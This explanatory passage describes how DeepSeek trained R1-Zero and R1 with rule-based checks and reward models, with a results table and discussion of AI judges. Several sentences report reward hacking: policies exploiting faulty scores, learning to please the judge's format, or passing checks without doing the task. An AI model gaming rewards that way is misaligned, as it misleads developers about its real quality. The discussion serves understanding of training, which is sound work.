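DeepSeek used these checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Its reward was the sum of a score for the correct answer and a score for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also became much longer, even though the reward didn't include length, so longer responses after training aren't always a sign of a biased score.

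DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The run was large, with more than 5 million responses over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty would have done little to stop a policy from exploiting a faulty score, because its β was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

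Checking only the final answer leaves everything else unjudged. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and the model did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore added example responses, a reward for using one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety when training its main model, DeepSeek-R1. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

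DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report results before and after both stages of reinforcement learning.

| | Before the reasoning stage | After the reasoning stage | Before the final stage | After the final stage |
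|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Training on reasoning improved mathematics far more than answers to general requests, which improved most in the final stage. That final gain may overstate the improvement people would notice, because AI judges score both benchmarks that measured it, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. DeepSeek had also used Arena-Hard's prompt format to have DeepSeek-V3 compare responses for the reward model, so the policy may have learned to write what that kind of judge scores highly.

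No program can determine whether a poem is moving, advice is tactful or a summary is fair to both sides of a dispute. Guo and colleagues list a reliable verifier among the main requirements for their method. Even where a check exists, a policy may learn to pass it without doing the task.

### How developers combine the signals

According to DeepSeek's account of R1, automatic checks determined the rewards for responses to reasoning problems. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only that set's reward model scored the response. DeepSeek therefore didn't have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety on the same prompt, but its safety model never scored responses to the helpfulness prompts.

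Accounts from 2026, such as those of OpenAI's Nerdy personality and the research system DEEPRUBRIC, show that developers still combine several signals. Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI write that weak judges remain common in rubric training partly because strong ones are much more expensive to run.
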